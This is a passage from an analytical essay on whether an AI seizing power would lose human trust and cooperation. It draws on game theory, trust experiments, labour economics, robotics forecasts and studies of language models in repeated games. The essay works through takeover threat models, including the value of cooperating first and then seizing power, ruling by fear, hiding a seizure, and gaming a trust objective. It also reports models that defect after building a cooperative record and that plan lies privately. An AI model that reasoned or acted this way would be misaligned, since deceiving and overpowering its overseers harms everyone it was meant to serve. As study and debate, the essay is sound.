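The hope of reform makes betrayal worthwhile. If the government's type could never change, a single confiscation would end production for good. An opportunist that people thought might be trustworthy would then never confiscate, because taxing forever is worth 20 and confiscating once only 10. Phelan proves that betrayal returns with even a tiny chance of change, provided that everyone's behaviour depends only on what households currently believe. As the chance of reform approaches zero, full recovery takes longer and longer, but about 11% of households in this example would still produce right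 after a confiscation.

Phelan also describes a tougher response, in which nobody produces for several rounds after a confiscation. The prospect of losing the taxes from those rounds could deter the government from confiscating once trust returned, but in the example the boycott is too short. Households can keep it up for at most four rounds, since by then they think the government is probably trustworthy. The taxes the government would lose are worth less than 8, which is less than the 10 it gains by confiscating. If an opportunist had only a 0.2% chance of reforming each round, households could hold out for eight rounds, and the lost taxes would be worth more than 11, enough to deter confiscation.

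An AI that nobody could retrain or replace would look more like the government that never changes. People would have little reason to think it had reformed, so it might lose their trust for good. That risk should make it more reluctant to seize power if it needs what people produce. But this holds only if people can withdraw, as in the repeated trust game.

### Promises, apologies and lies

Experiments with people suggest that trust can recover quite quickly after open selfishness, but much less well after a lie. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) gave each of 262 participants $6 a round. Participants could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it grew to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious and scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

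Before the first two rounds, half the participants had received messages promising that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise of $9 in every future round, some an apology, some both and some neither. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that, among those who received neither, earlier deception lowered the long-run chance of passing the money by 37 percentage points.

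If the partner hadn't lied, a promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points, though by the sixth round good behaviour alone had achieved almost as much. After deception, the same promise raised the share by only about 7 points. The apology had no significant effect in either case, perhaps because it included no explanation or offer of repayment.

Lying would have been profitable for the partner only briefly. Averaged over all the later messages, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for an equally selfish partner that sent no false promises. Over the next four rounds, the lying partner would have earned $3.95 a round and the other $6.48, leaving the lying partner about $3 behind in total after six rounds.

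The experiment made trust easier to recover than it might be elsewhere, because participants saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money. Normally, someone who walks away stops seeing whether the other party has improved. The stakes were also tiny, and most participants were students who knew nothing about their partner. Even so, they passed money less often once they heard that the next round was the last. Four rounds of good behaviour had not convinced them that the partner would be fair when it had nothing more to gain.

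An AI that took control after promising loyalty for years would be in the position of the lying partner, with far more to explain. *Denials and apologies* reports two experiments with 465 participants in which denying responsibility repaired trust better than apologising when the offence cast doubt on someone's integrity. Denial may therefore be the more effective response, but it would be little help to an AI that was visibly running the country.

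The AI's motives might matter, though. In *Prosocial Lies*, which covers four studies, people were more willing to pass money to someone who had told a lie to help another person. An AI might say it had deceived everyone for their own good, but people would have to believe this, and its seizure of power would be evidence against it.

### Mistrust among the victims

Seizure can also damage people's trust in one another. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combines records of the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades with a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. It compares trust among about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot).

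People from groups heavily raided for slaves trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. An increase of one standard deviation in the study's measure of slave exports was associated with about 0.15 points less trust in neighbours. The effect is modest, with exports explaining only about 1% of the variation in that trust, but it appears more than a century after the slave trade ended.

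How people were enslaved may explain why the damage to trust reached families. A German missionary interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone in the 1840s. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them and armies just under 25%, while relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. People could also sell others to get guns for their own protection, so mistrust was often sensible.

Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast to test whether the raided groups had been less trusting from the start, since slavers took fewer people from inland. Africans whose ancestors lived further inland are more trusting today, while distance from the coast makes no significant difference in Asia or Europe. They also found that the history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where the person now lives. This suggests that families passed mistrust down, and that bad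 local institutions aren't the whole explanation.

Later work gives some reason for caution. *Narrow and scientific replication* confirmed the result with survey data from 2008. Zanella (2025), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, also reproduced the original estimates but did not find some of the central results in more recent surveys. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) warns that studies of this kind can mistake similarities between neighbouring places for the effects of history. However, Cao and Rusch (2025), in *Modern Slavery and Mistrust*, found lower trust in the parts of Romania and India where modern slavery is more common.

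If the effect is real, an AI that ruled by violence could leave people less able to work together, and so less productive, for generations. That would matter only to an AI that wanted their output for that long. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years, and the foreign merchants who profited from it didn't have to live in the communities it damaged.

### What a reputation for toughness can do

A ruler whom nobody trusts can still have a useful reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, consider a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If a competitor opens, the store can give way or start a price war that hurts them both. If everyone knows the store dislikes price wars, it has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the town before would deter nobody, and so on back to the first. The store therefore never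 fights, and every competitor opens.

This changes if there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose a competitor gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. Even a one in a thousand chance that the store likes price wars will keep competitors out while more than ten towns remain. At that stage, even a store that hates fighting would fight, because giving way once would prove it weak and bring in every later competitor.

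The same reasoning suggests that an AI could keep people from rebelling without wanting to hurt anyone. But this works less well on people who have already lost most of what they had, because they have less to lose if a rebellion fails. With n rounds left, a challenger stays out if the chance that the other side enjoys fighting is greater than bⁿ, where b is the gain from a successful challenge and 1 − b is the loss from a failed one. If b is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a one in a thousand chance deters challengers only when at least 66 rounds remain.

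An AI that ruled by fear might have to spend resources crushing even a harmless protest, because in the model one concession destroys its reputation. Kreps and Wilson find that if the same challenger keeps coming back and might also be tough, both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first. Someone who meets the ruler only once has little reason to hold out like this. An AI would therefore prefer to face people one at a time, while an organised resistance could build a reputation of its own.

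### What force gets from people who work

The competitor in this model only has to stay away, and the store can easily see whether it has. Getting someone to work is harder. If a worker gains 4 by being careless and the AI checks a tenth of the work, the penalty for carelessness has to be more than 40. If the AI checks everything, a penalty just over 4 is enough. An AI that could easily monitor people could therefore get more work out of them with milder threats, at least where it can recognise good work.

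On cotton plantations in the American South, overseers could weigh the cotton each enslaved person picked in a day. Forced labour has also produced highly skilled work. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber in a prison design bureau run by the secret police. But prisoners in these bureaus ate better than those in labour camps and could hope for release, so their jailers used incentives as well as threats. Concentration camp prisoners who built V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany had much less to hope for, and some of them sabotaged the rockets even though guards hanged suspected saboteurs.

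Some things are hard to get by force because the ruler doesn't know they exist. An AI can order a patient to take a drug and check that he has swallowed it, but it can't punish him for hiding a symptom that only he can feel, unless it can find the symptom some other way. An engineer can likewise keep quiet about a flaw he has noticed or a better design he has thought of. If the AI punishes bad results, people also have a reason to hide their mistakes from it.

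Surveillance that depends on informers can do more harm. Nunn and Wantchekon compare the slave trade to communist East Germany, where a person's best option was often to inform for the Stasi, the secret police, even on people close to them. An AI that watched through cameras and computers wouldn't need informers, so it might do less of this harm.

Watching people reduces an AI's need to trust them, but it doesn't make them trust the AI. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier points out that she can't always guard her stamp collection, so she has to leave it with someone she trusts. An AI with enough cameras could guard nearly everything itself. In a later essay, quoted in the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier observes that trust requires limited knowledge of the other party and usually even less control, and concludes that an all-knowing, all-powerful God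 would be unable to trust anyone. An AI close to that position would not need to trust its subjects, but they would still have to decide what to tell it.

### Trust on demand

An AI in control might tell people to trust it and point out, correctly, that everyone would be better off if they did. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that this can't produce full trust, because the reasons for which we trust someone to do something concern whether that person will do it rather than the benefits of trusting them.

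Hieronymi illustrates trust with an exercise from drama classes, in which a student stands in the middle of a circle, shuts her eyes and falls backwards. The student may fall because she believes the others will catch her, or she may doubt it and fall anyway because it would be good for the group. Hieronymi says that in the second case the student entrusts herself to the others but doesn't fully trust them. A threat could also make the student fall, but it would give her even less reason to believe the others will catch her.

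Some philosophers don't think trust requires belief. Karen Jones, whose account Hieronymi discusses, describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that they will respond well to the thought that we are counting on them. An AI that seized power from people who were counting on it would give them strong evidence that it doesn't respond that way.

Baier didn't think that trust normally begins with a decision. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she denies that it has to start with a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage. According to *Baier's Hume*, she took unchosen trust as the starting point and thought that the loss of trust needs explaining, not an abrupt switch from distrust to trust. An AI that had taken control would need people to make that switch.

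*Trust and Will* (2019) disagrees with Hieronymi and argues that we can choose to trust someone without positive evidence that they deserve it. But it accepts that we can't trust someone we judge unworthy of trust. So even on this more permissive view, people couldn't decide to trust an AI whose seizure of power had convinced them it was untrustworthy.

For most purposes an AI wouldn't need trust in this full sense. In Phelan's example, 24% of households produce when they think there is only a 2% chance that the government is trustworthy. They are gambling, but the ruler still gets their output. Full trust would be more useful to an AI, because people who have no doubts check less and volunteer more. Only an AI that wanted sincere trust for its own sake would need it, and using threats would defeat that purpose.

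Persuasion is a more serious alternative than force, because it can change what people believe about the AI. In Phelan's example, raising people's belief that the AI is trustworthy from 2% to just over 50% would be enough to make every household produce at once. For people who follow Bayes' rule, that takes evidence more than 49 times as likely to come from a trustworthy AI as from an opportunist, so a speech that both would be equally likely to give wouldn't help.

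But people don't always reason like this. The participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment knew that their partner lost nothing by making a promise, yet a promise still persuaded many of them if their partner hadn't lied earlier. An AI might be far more persuasive than one handwritten sentence. It could also control the evidence by hiding what it had taken, inventing a good record or blaming the seizure on someone else.

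If an AI could create trust by deceiving people, trust would be one more thing it could take. It would then have little to lose by seizing power, and might not need force, since people who believed whatever it told them could hand over control themselves. But they would have to keep believing it despite what they could see for themselves, such as whether their wages arrived, and even after learning how persuasive it was. Someone who knows that an AI could convince her it was honest, whether or not it was, has no reason to treat her confidence as evidence of its honesty, though she may still feel confident.

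## How long an AI would need willing people

An AI that makes enemies of people loses something only if it still needs what they provide willingly. It might need their cooperation as a means to something else. An AI that wants paperclips needs miners, suppliers, engineers who know how a particular furnace behaves, and a company that can legally sign contracts for it. People's free cooperation might also be part of what the AI wants. It might want to deserve its patients' trust, for example, or enjoy fair trade for its own sake.

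The first kind of need ends when the AI finds a substitute. Robots can replace miners, and an AI that controls the courts no longer needs a company to sign contracts for it. An AI that drives people away loses at most what it would take to replace them. If people's work is worth 500 units of resources to the AI, and machines that do the same work would take 400 to build, it risks losing 400, and that falls to 20 once the machines take only 20 to build.

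An AI with the second kind of need wants people's free cooperation itself, so it can't use a substitute. A chess player who wants to win a fair game gains nothing by moving the pieces while her opponent is out of the room. Such an AI would lose people's free cooperation by seizing power, no matter how strong it became.

### Why an AI might hire people who are worse at everything

An AI might go on hiring people even after it became better than them at every task. Suppose it has 100 hours of computing a day, which it can spend on designing useful things or on repairing its own machines. It works faster than a person at both:

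| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The AI needs 40 repairs a day. Doing them itself would take 10 hours, in which it could make 200 designs. If it instead pays people one design per repair, it gives up 40 designs and ends up 160 ahead. The people gain too, because they receive 40 designs for 40 hours of repairs and could have made only four themselves in that time. Economists say that people have a comparative advantage in repairs, because they give up fewer designs per repair than the AI does.

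Salib and Goldstein use this idea to argue that human work could stay valuable to AIs for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. However clever it becomes, it can always find more primes with another hour of computing, so it might give a person a vaccine formula in exchange for looking after its servers.

Greater ability doesn't necessarily end this trade. If the AI in the table became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up five designs for each repair. But if it became ten times faster only at repairs, it would give up half a design for each one, so it wouldn't pay a person more than that. A person who made eight repairs a day could then earn at most four designs. If food and housing cost the equivalent of eight designs a day, that person couldn't live on the wage, even though people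 would still have the comparative advantage in repairs.

Pay could also fall if too many people wanted the work. Five people working eight hours a day can do all 40 repairs. If a thousand people compete for those five jobs, the pay might fall close to a tenth of a design per repair, which is what they could make on their own. The AI's need for repairs would then give it a reason to keep five people alive and well, but not the other 995.

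Comparative advantage explains who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, but argues that AI able to do all human work could break the pattern. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a comparison with horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* observes that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished even now.

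Dealing with people also takes time. Filan suggested to Salib that an AI's server racks might be so delicate that explaining how to sweep them would be more trouble than doing it, for instance if only a certain kind of broom could touch some parts. Salib agreed that this could happen. In the example, a repair takes the AI 15 minutes, so it gains nothing by hiring someone if explaining the job and checking the result also takes 15 minutes. An AI that had angered its workers would probably have to check their work more because it could trust them less.

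### When people's energy is worth more than their work

Comparative advantage shows that an AI can do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking what they have.

Suppose the AI in the example is short of energy, and its computers use 4 kilowatt-hours for each hour they run. Each kilowatt-hour is then worth five designs. A person who uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and transport uses energy that the AI could turn into 120 designs. The person's eight repairs save the AI at most 40 designs. Even if people worked for nothing, the AI would gain more by taking their energy and doing the repairs itself.

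If the AI instead has plenty of energy but too few chips, it can give people food and electricity it would hardly miss in exchange for their work, and use the chips for designs, since people don't need AI chips to live. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their argument depends on chips, not energy, being scarce. If energy is the scarce resource, they expect an AI to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

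A shortage of chips probably wouldn't last forever, since factories can make more. But each new chip needs electricity, so eventually the shortage would be of energy, or of land for solar panels. An AI could buy land and energy from people peacefully, but once it had bought everything they were willing to sell, it would again need a reason to value their work.

### What robots can do now

Salib and Goldstein give folding laundry as an example of work that people still do far better than machines. It remains a good example, though robots have improved quickly this autumn.

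*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on physical work by giving them control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept its notes, then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing tunes on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

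Robots do better at narrow jobs on real factory floors. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents what Google DeepMind calls its most capable model yet for controlling robots. The model helped a humanoid sort metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time, though Google didn't disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In household tasks, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, while its predecessor always failed at both (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

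At a 96% success rate per step, a process with 50 steps would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. Somebody has to be there to fix mistakes such as a dropped bracket. An AI that had driven everyone out of the factory would need robots that could correct their own mistakes and repair each other.

Progress in robotics may be speeding up. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best system's odds of beating an older reference model rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the company's index, ahead of every system built for robots. If the pace continued, within a year the best system would finish nine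 in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test that uses real robots.

Three months is a short period to forecast from, and robot forecasts have a poor record. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every household would have one by 2020. They think the robots are coming this time. But in their tests, which they designed to bring out failures, AI models controlling a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings. One of the smaller models brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

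### When AI could run its own supply chain

An AI would need people until machines could mine quartz, make it into chips, build power stations and repair all the equipment involved. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after everyone had died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

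The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need people for much longer. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares his forecast with Cotra's. Lee's median is 50 years until AI no longer needs people, with less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does. He has seen delivery robots that worked well six years ago spread far more slowly than he expected. Human hands also have a fine sense of touch that robots lack, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week.

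Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their software. Recent general-purpose models support her view, since they improved robots without changing their bodies. But the robots would still have to be built, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. It also finds that the output of more mature types of robot might double every 10 to 16 months. If humanoid production grew at that rate from about 17,000 a year, it would reach 100 million a year in roughly ten to seventeen years. An AI much better than people at engineering might find a faster way, and Cotra also takes seriously the possibility of tiny self-copying machines that work more like bacteria.

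Some of the knowledge people contribute isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that cleverer AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. If she's right about the training, AIs will have much of the knowledge that makes people hard to replace before any AI tries to seize power.

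The number of people an AI needs also matters. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. An AI would struggle to force that many people to work, or to find that many willing to betray everyone else. If it needed only a thousand, it could manage with a few volunteers and some threats. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low soon, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world. Even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the rest.

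Seizing power might benefit an AI long before it could match what people do. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages for any industry. At "adequacy", machines could just about keep producing without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

Suppose people and an AI together produce 100 a year, and the AI gets half. If it seizes power, people stop working, and it produces only 10 a year until it has built enough robots to produce 100 by itself. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95, cooperating forever is worth 1,000 to it. If building the robots takes five years, a seizure that is sure to succeed is worth about 1,593. Such a seizure would still be worth more than cooperating if building them took 15 years.

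An AI that is patient enough can therefore accept a long period of poverty, but only after it has reached adequacy. Until then, its power stations would fail before it could replace the people who run them. The need for human work restrains an AI most strongly during this earlier period, although forced labour could weaken that restraint.

The AI in the example would do even better, getting about 1,774, if it cooperated for five years while people helped build the robots and then seized power. Trade restrains an AI only while the AI can't foresee an end to it, so Filan asked Salib whether people should avoid finding out how long their work would stay valuable. That probably wouldn't help, because an AI running the robot factories would know better than anyone when it could do without people.

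### An AI that wants to be trusted

Robots can't replace people for an AI that values human trust for its own sake. One proposal, debated on an online forum, would therefore make human trust the AI's goal. Its supporters argue that such an AI would avoid deceiving people, because being discovered would destroy the trust it wanted. They say it would also keep people safe and be open about what it was doing, to earn more trust.

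Critics replied that an AI needs some measure of trust to aim at, and that it could learn to manipulate any measure. If the measure were a survey, the AI would be honest until it could reliably fake the answers. Supporters accepted that they had left out the hardest part, which was to define trust in a way that excluded drugging people, for example. Much depends on the definition:

| What the AI wants | How it could get this after seizing power |
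|---|---|
| High scores in surveys | Falsify the answers |
| People who sincerely believe in it | Hide the seizure, control the news or drug people |
| As many trusting people as possible | Create people who trust easily |
| The highest possible share of people who trust it | Get rid of those who don't |
| Trust that it deserves, from people free to refuse it | None |

The third and fourth goals show why ruling out lies isn't enough. Suppose 60 out of 100 people trust the AI. If it wants the highest share of people to trust it, it can reach 100% by removing the other 40. If it wants the highest number, it can ignore them and create a thousand people who trust it. It might not have to deceive anyone in either case.

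Only the last goal gives the AI a lasting reason not to seize power, but it is the hardest to define. One supporter of the proposal expected the AI to become a benevolent dictator that won people over without force or deception. If people chose this freely, it wouldn't count as seizing power. But they would have to stay free to change their minds, and an AI that could shape what everyone learned and wanted might ensure that nobody did. People also disagree about whom to trust, so an AI might earn one group's trust by doing things that another group considered hostile.

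It isn't clear how an AI would come to have such a goal. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs. That wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also have to care whether those people were willing. A king can prefer handmade carpets without minding whether somebody forced the weavers to make them. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI has the goals its developers intend. Developers who could reliably make an AI care whether people are willing could probably also give it the simpler goal of leaving people in control.

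An AI might still pick up some concern for willing cooperation along with its other goals. Suppose it has 80% of the trust it wants and would lose all of it by seizing power. Peaceful work would give it 50% of everything else it wants, and a seizure would give it 95%. It would hold back only if trust made up more than 36% of what it cares about. If people offered better terms, so that peaceful work gave it 90% of everything else, trust would need to make up only about 6%.

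## What current AI systems do when trust can be exploited

As long as cooperation benefits an AI, it is hard to tell whether the AI values cooperation for its own sake or only for the benefit. The difference should show in the last round of a game, when a player who cares only about points should defect. Researchers have tested language models in games like this, and the models behave very differently from one another.

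### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The models played 7,668 ten-round cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a common fund. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompts included the payoffs, the moves so far and the number of rounds, and labeled the two choices with neutral letters such as J and F.

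Over ten rounds against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, so a model optimizing only for points would have an incentive to look trustworthy until the last round.

| Model | Games | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
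| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso sorts the models by how they act in final rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating, defined as cooperating in more than half of final rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash built up a cooperative record and then defected. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini defected throughout, as did the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

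Some models don't fit any of these groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost never cooperated in round ten, but they were already cooperating in fewer than half of their games by round nine. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by about half at the end. People in similar experiments usually cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds. The most cooperative Claude models cooperated far more often than that, and the Gemini 3 models less often.

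In round nine, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate. In round ten, Opus 4.6 continued as before, but Gemini 3 Pro defected in every game. Someone who had watched only round nine would have had no good reason to trust one model more than the other.

Opus 4.6 was also steadier than one might infer from its 57%. Its partners followed fixed scripts, and some always defected. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Most of its defections in round ten were therefore probably replies to partners that had defected.

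The nine frontier models played only 56 to 90 of these games each, once for each combination of game and partner, and never against another AI. Opus 4.6 played 72, so its true final-round rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 68%. Even the low end of that range is far from Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 61, so the difference between the two is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain the order of the top three Claude models.

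A model's successor may also behave differently. Across all rounds, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, and nobody could have predicted their play from these results.

### Textbook answers and small sacrifices

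Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour shows that a language model can recognise when its reputation stops mattering and act accordingly without being told to. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. This resembles the opportunist in Kreps and colleagues' theory, who imitates a cooperative player until near the end.

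But the ten-round prisoner's dilemma is a standard exercise in game theory, and the textbook answer for the last round is to defect. A model given only a list of payoffs and a round number may simply be solving the exercise. The points have no use and don't carry over from one game to the next. Its defection is good evidence that it can follow the argument for defecting, but not that it has a lasting goal it would pursue outside the game. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and goals in the prompts, which might have helped to separate these explanations, but didn't do so on a large scale.

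Cooperation in the last round is just as hard to interpret. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because they were still writing about fairness in round ten, but accepts that they may just not tend to reason backward from the last round.

Even if the models do value loyalty, they gave up very little for it. Cooperating in the last round of the standard game means passing up 2 points. A model that valued loyalty at 3 points would cooperate every time, but would still betray its partner for 1,000. None of these games offered a prize so large that the winner would never need a partner again, so we can't tell from them what a model would do with a decisive advantage.

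### Promises and private plans

People often have to decide whether to trust an AI based on what it says it will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their word when nothing forces them to. The study put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds and repeated each set-up 20 times. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They were told to maximise their own outcome and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

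In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Whatever the others order, a diner gets 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish than the cheap one. But each gets 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one.

GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in this game, and the lie was nearly always already in their private plans. Opus 4.6 agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but started to admit it, so they hadn't become more cooperative. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in the opposite direction. They said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and earned almost 3 each, so a high rate of broken promises doesn't always mean that anyone was cheated.

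Agents also became mostly honest without cooperating fully in a game where players could contribute up to 5 tokens to a fund, which grew by half before the group shared it equally. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 agents broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. Judging by their payoffs, GPT-5.2 agents were by then contributing almost nothing and Opus 4.6 agents about 2 tokens each.

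The agents' trust ratings followed honesty more closely than cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 played the restaurant game together, their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 even though everyone kept ordering the expensive dish. They had learned to rely on each other's announcements, but none could safely have ordered the cheap dish and counted on the others to do the same.

The same model could be honest in one game and dishonest in another. Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that secretly held back would usually reduce its own reward too. It broke 62% of its announcements in a game where someone had to volunteer and each agent was better off if another agent volunteered. A company that tested it only in the first game would have greatly overestimated its honesty.

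In groups that mixed different models, trusting the others lowered an agent's earnings. A single Llama agent dining with four Opus 4.6 agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62. When the Opus agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, and the Opus agents then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

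Shi and colleagues call a lie premeditated if it appears in the private plan, though what a model writes there may not reflect how it decides. Their prompt also asked separately what the agent planned to do and what it would announce, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

If models do write down their intentions, however, reading them might give some warning of a betrayal. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested 11 models in 24 games and compared what they did, what they wrote in their reasoning and what they told their partners. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Both knew when the game would end. Another AI model scored Kimi's reasoning and messages from 0 to 100:

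| Rounds | Cooperative motives in its reasoning | Self-interest in its reasoning | Cooperative tone in its messages | Strength of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Before the last round, Kimi's tone hardly changed, but the score for self-interest in its reasoning nearly doubled. Its promises also became vaguer, which an attentive partner might have noticed. In another example, an agent wrote in round nine, "I will keep cooperating to the end", then defected in round ten.

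Xie and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often models behave this way. Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the model doesn't learn to leave its intentions out.

### Unknown endings and visible reputations

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that hiding the length of a game could make play erratic, though in theory it should make cooperation easier. They had copies of Gemini Pro compete in two market games. When the prompt asked for the highest profit in the current round only, the models settled on the selfish outcome. When it asked for the highest total over a stated number of rounds, they changed their moves slowly and cautiously. Without any information about the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play.

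Getting the models to cooperate took more help. In one of the games, two players bid for shares of a resource. If both bid 0.5, each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and each makes 0.9. The models approached this outcome after the researchers explained in the prompt that lower bids would help everyone, and told them to match a partner's low bids and punish exploitation. This shows that the models could carry out a cooperative strategy, but the researchers had largely supplied it.

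In larger groups, the models came close to the best joint outcome only when they could see each player's moves and not just the total. Yao and colleagues also inferred from the models' reasoning that the models gave less weight to other players' profits as fewer rounds remained.

Shi and colleagues' agents didn't know when their games would end, and there was no general collapse in cooperation in round ten. In the common-fund game, the Opus 4.6 agents' payoffs were still rising slightly, which means they were paying in more. But there was no version with an announced end for comparison, so the hidden length may not be the reason cooperation continued.

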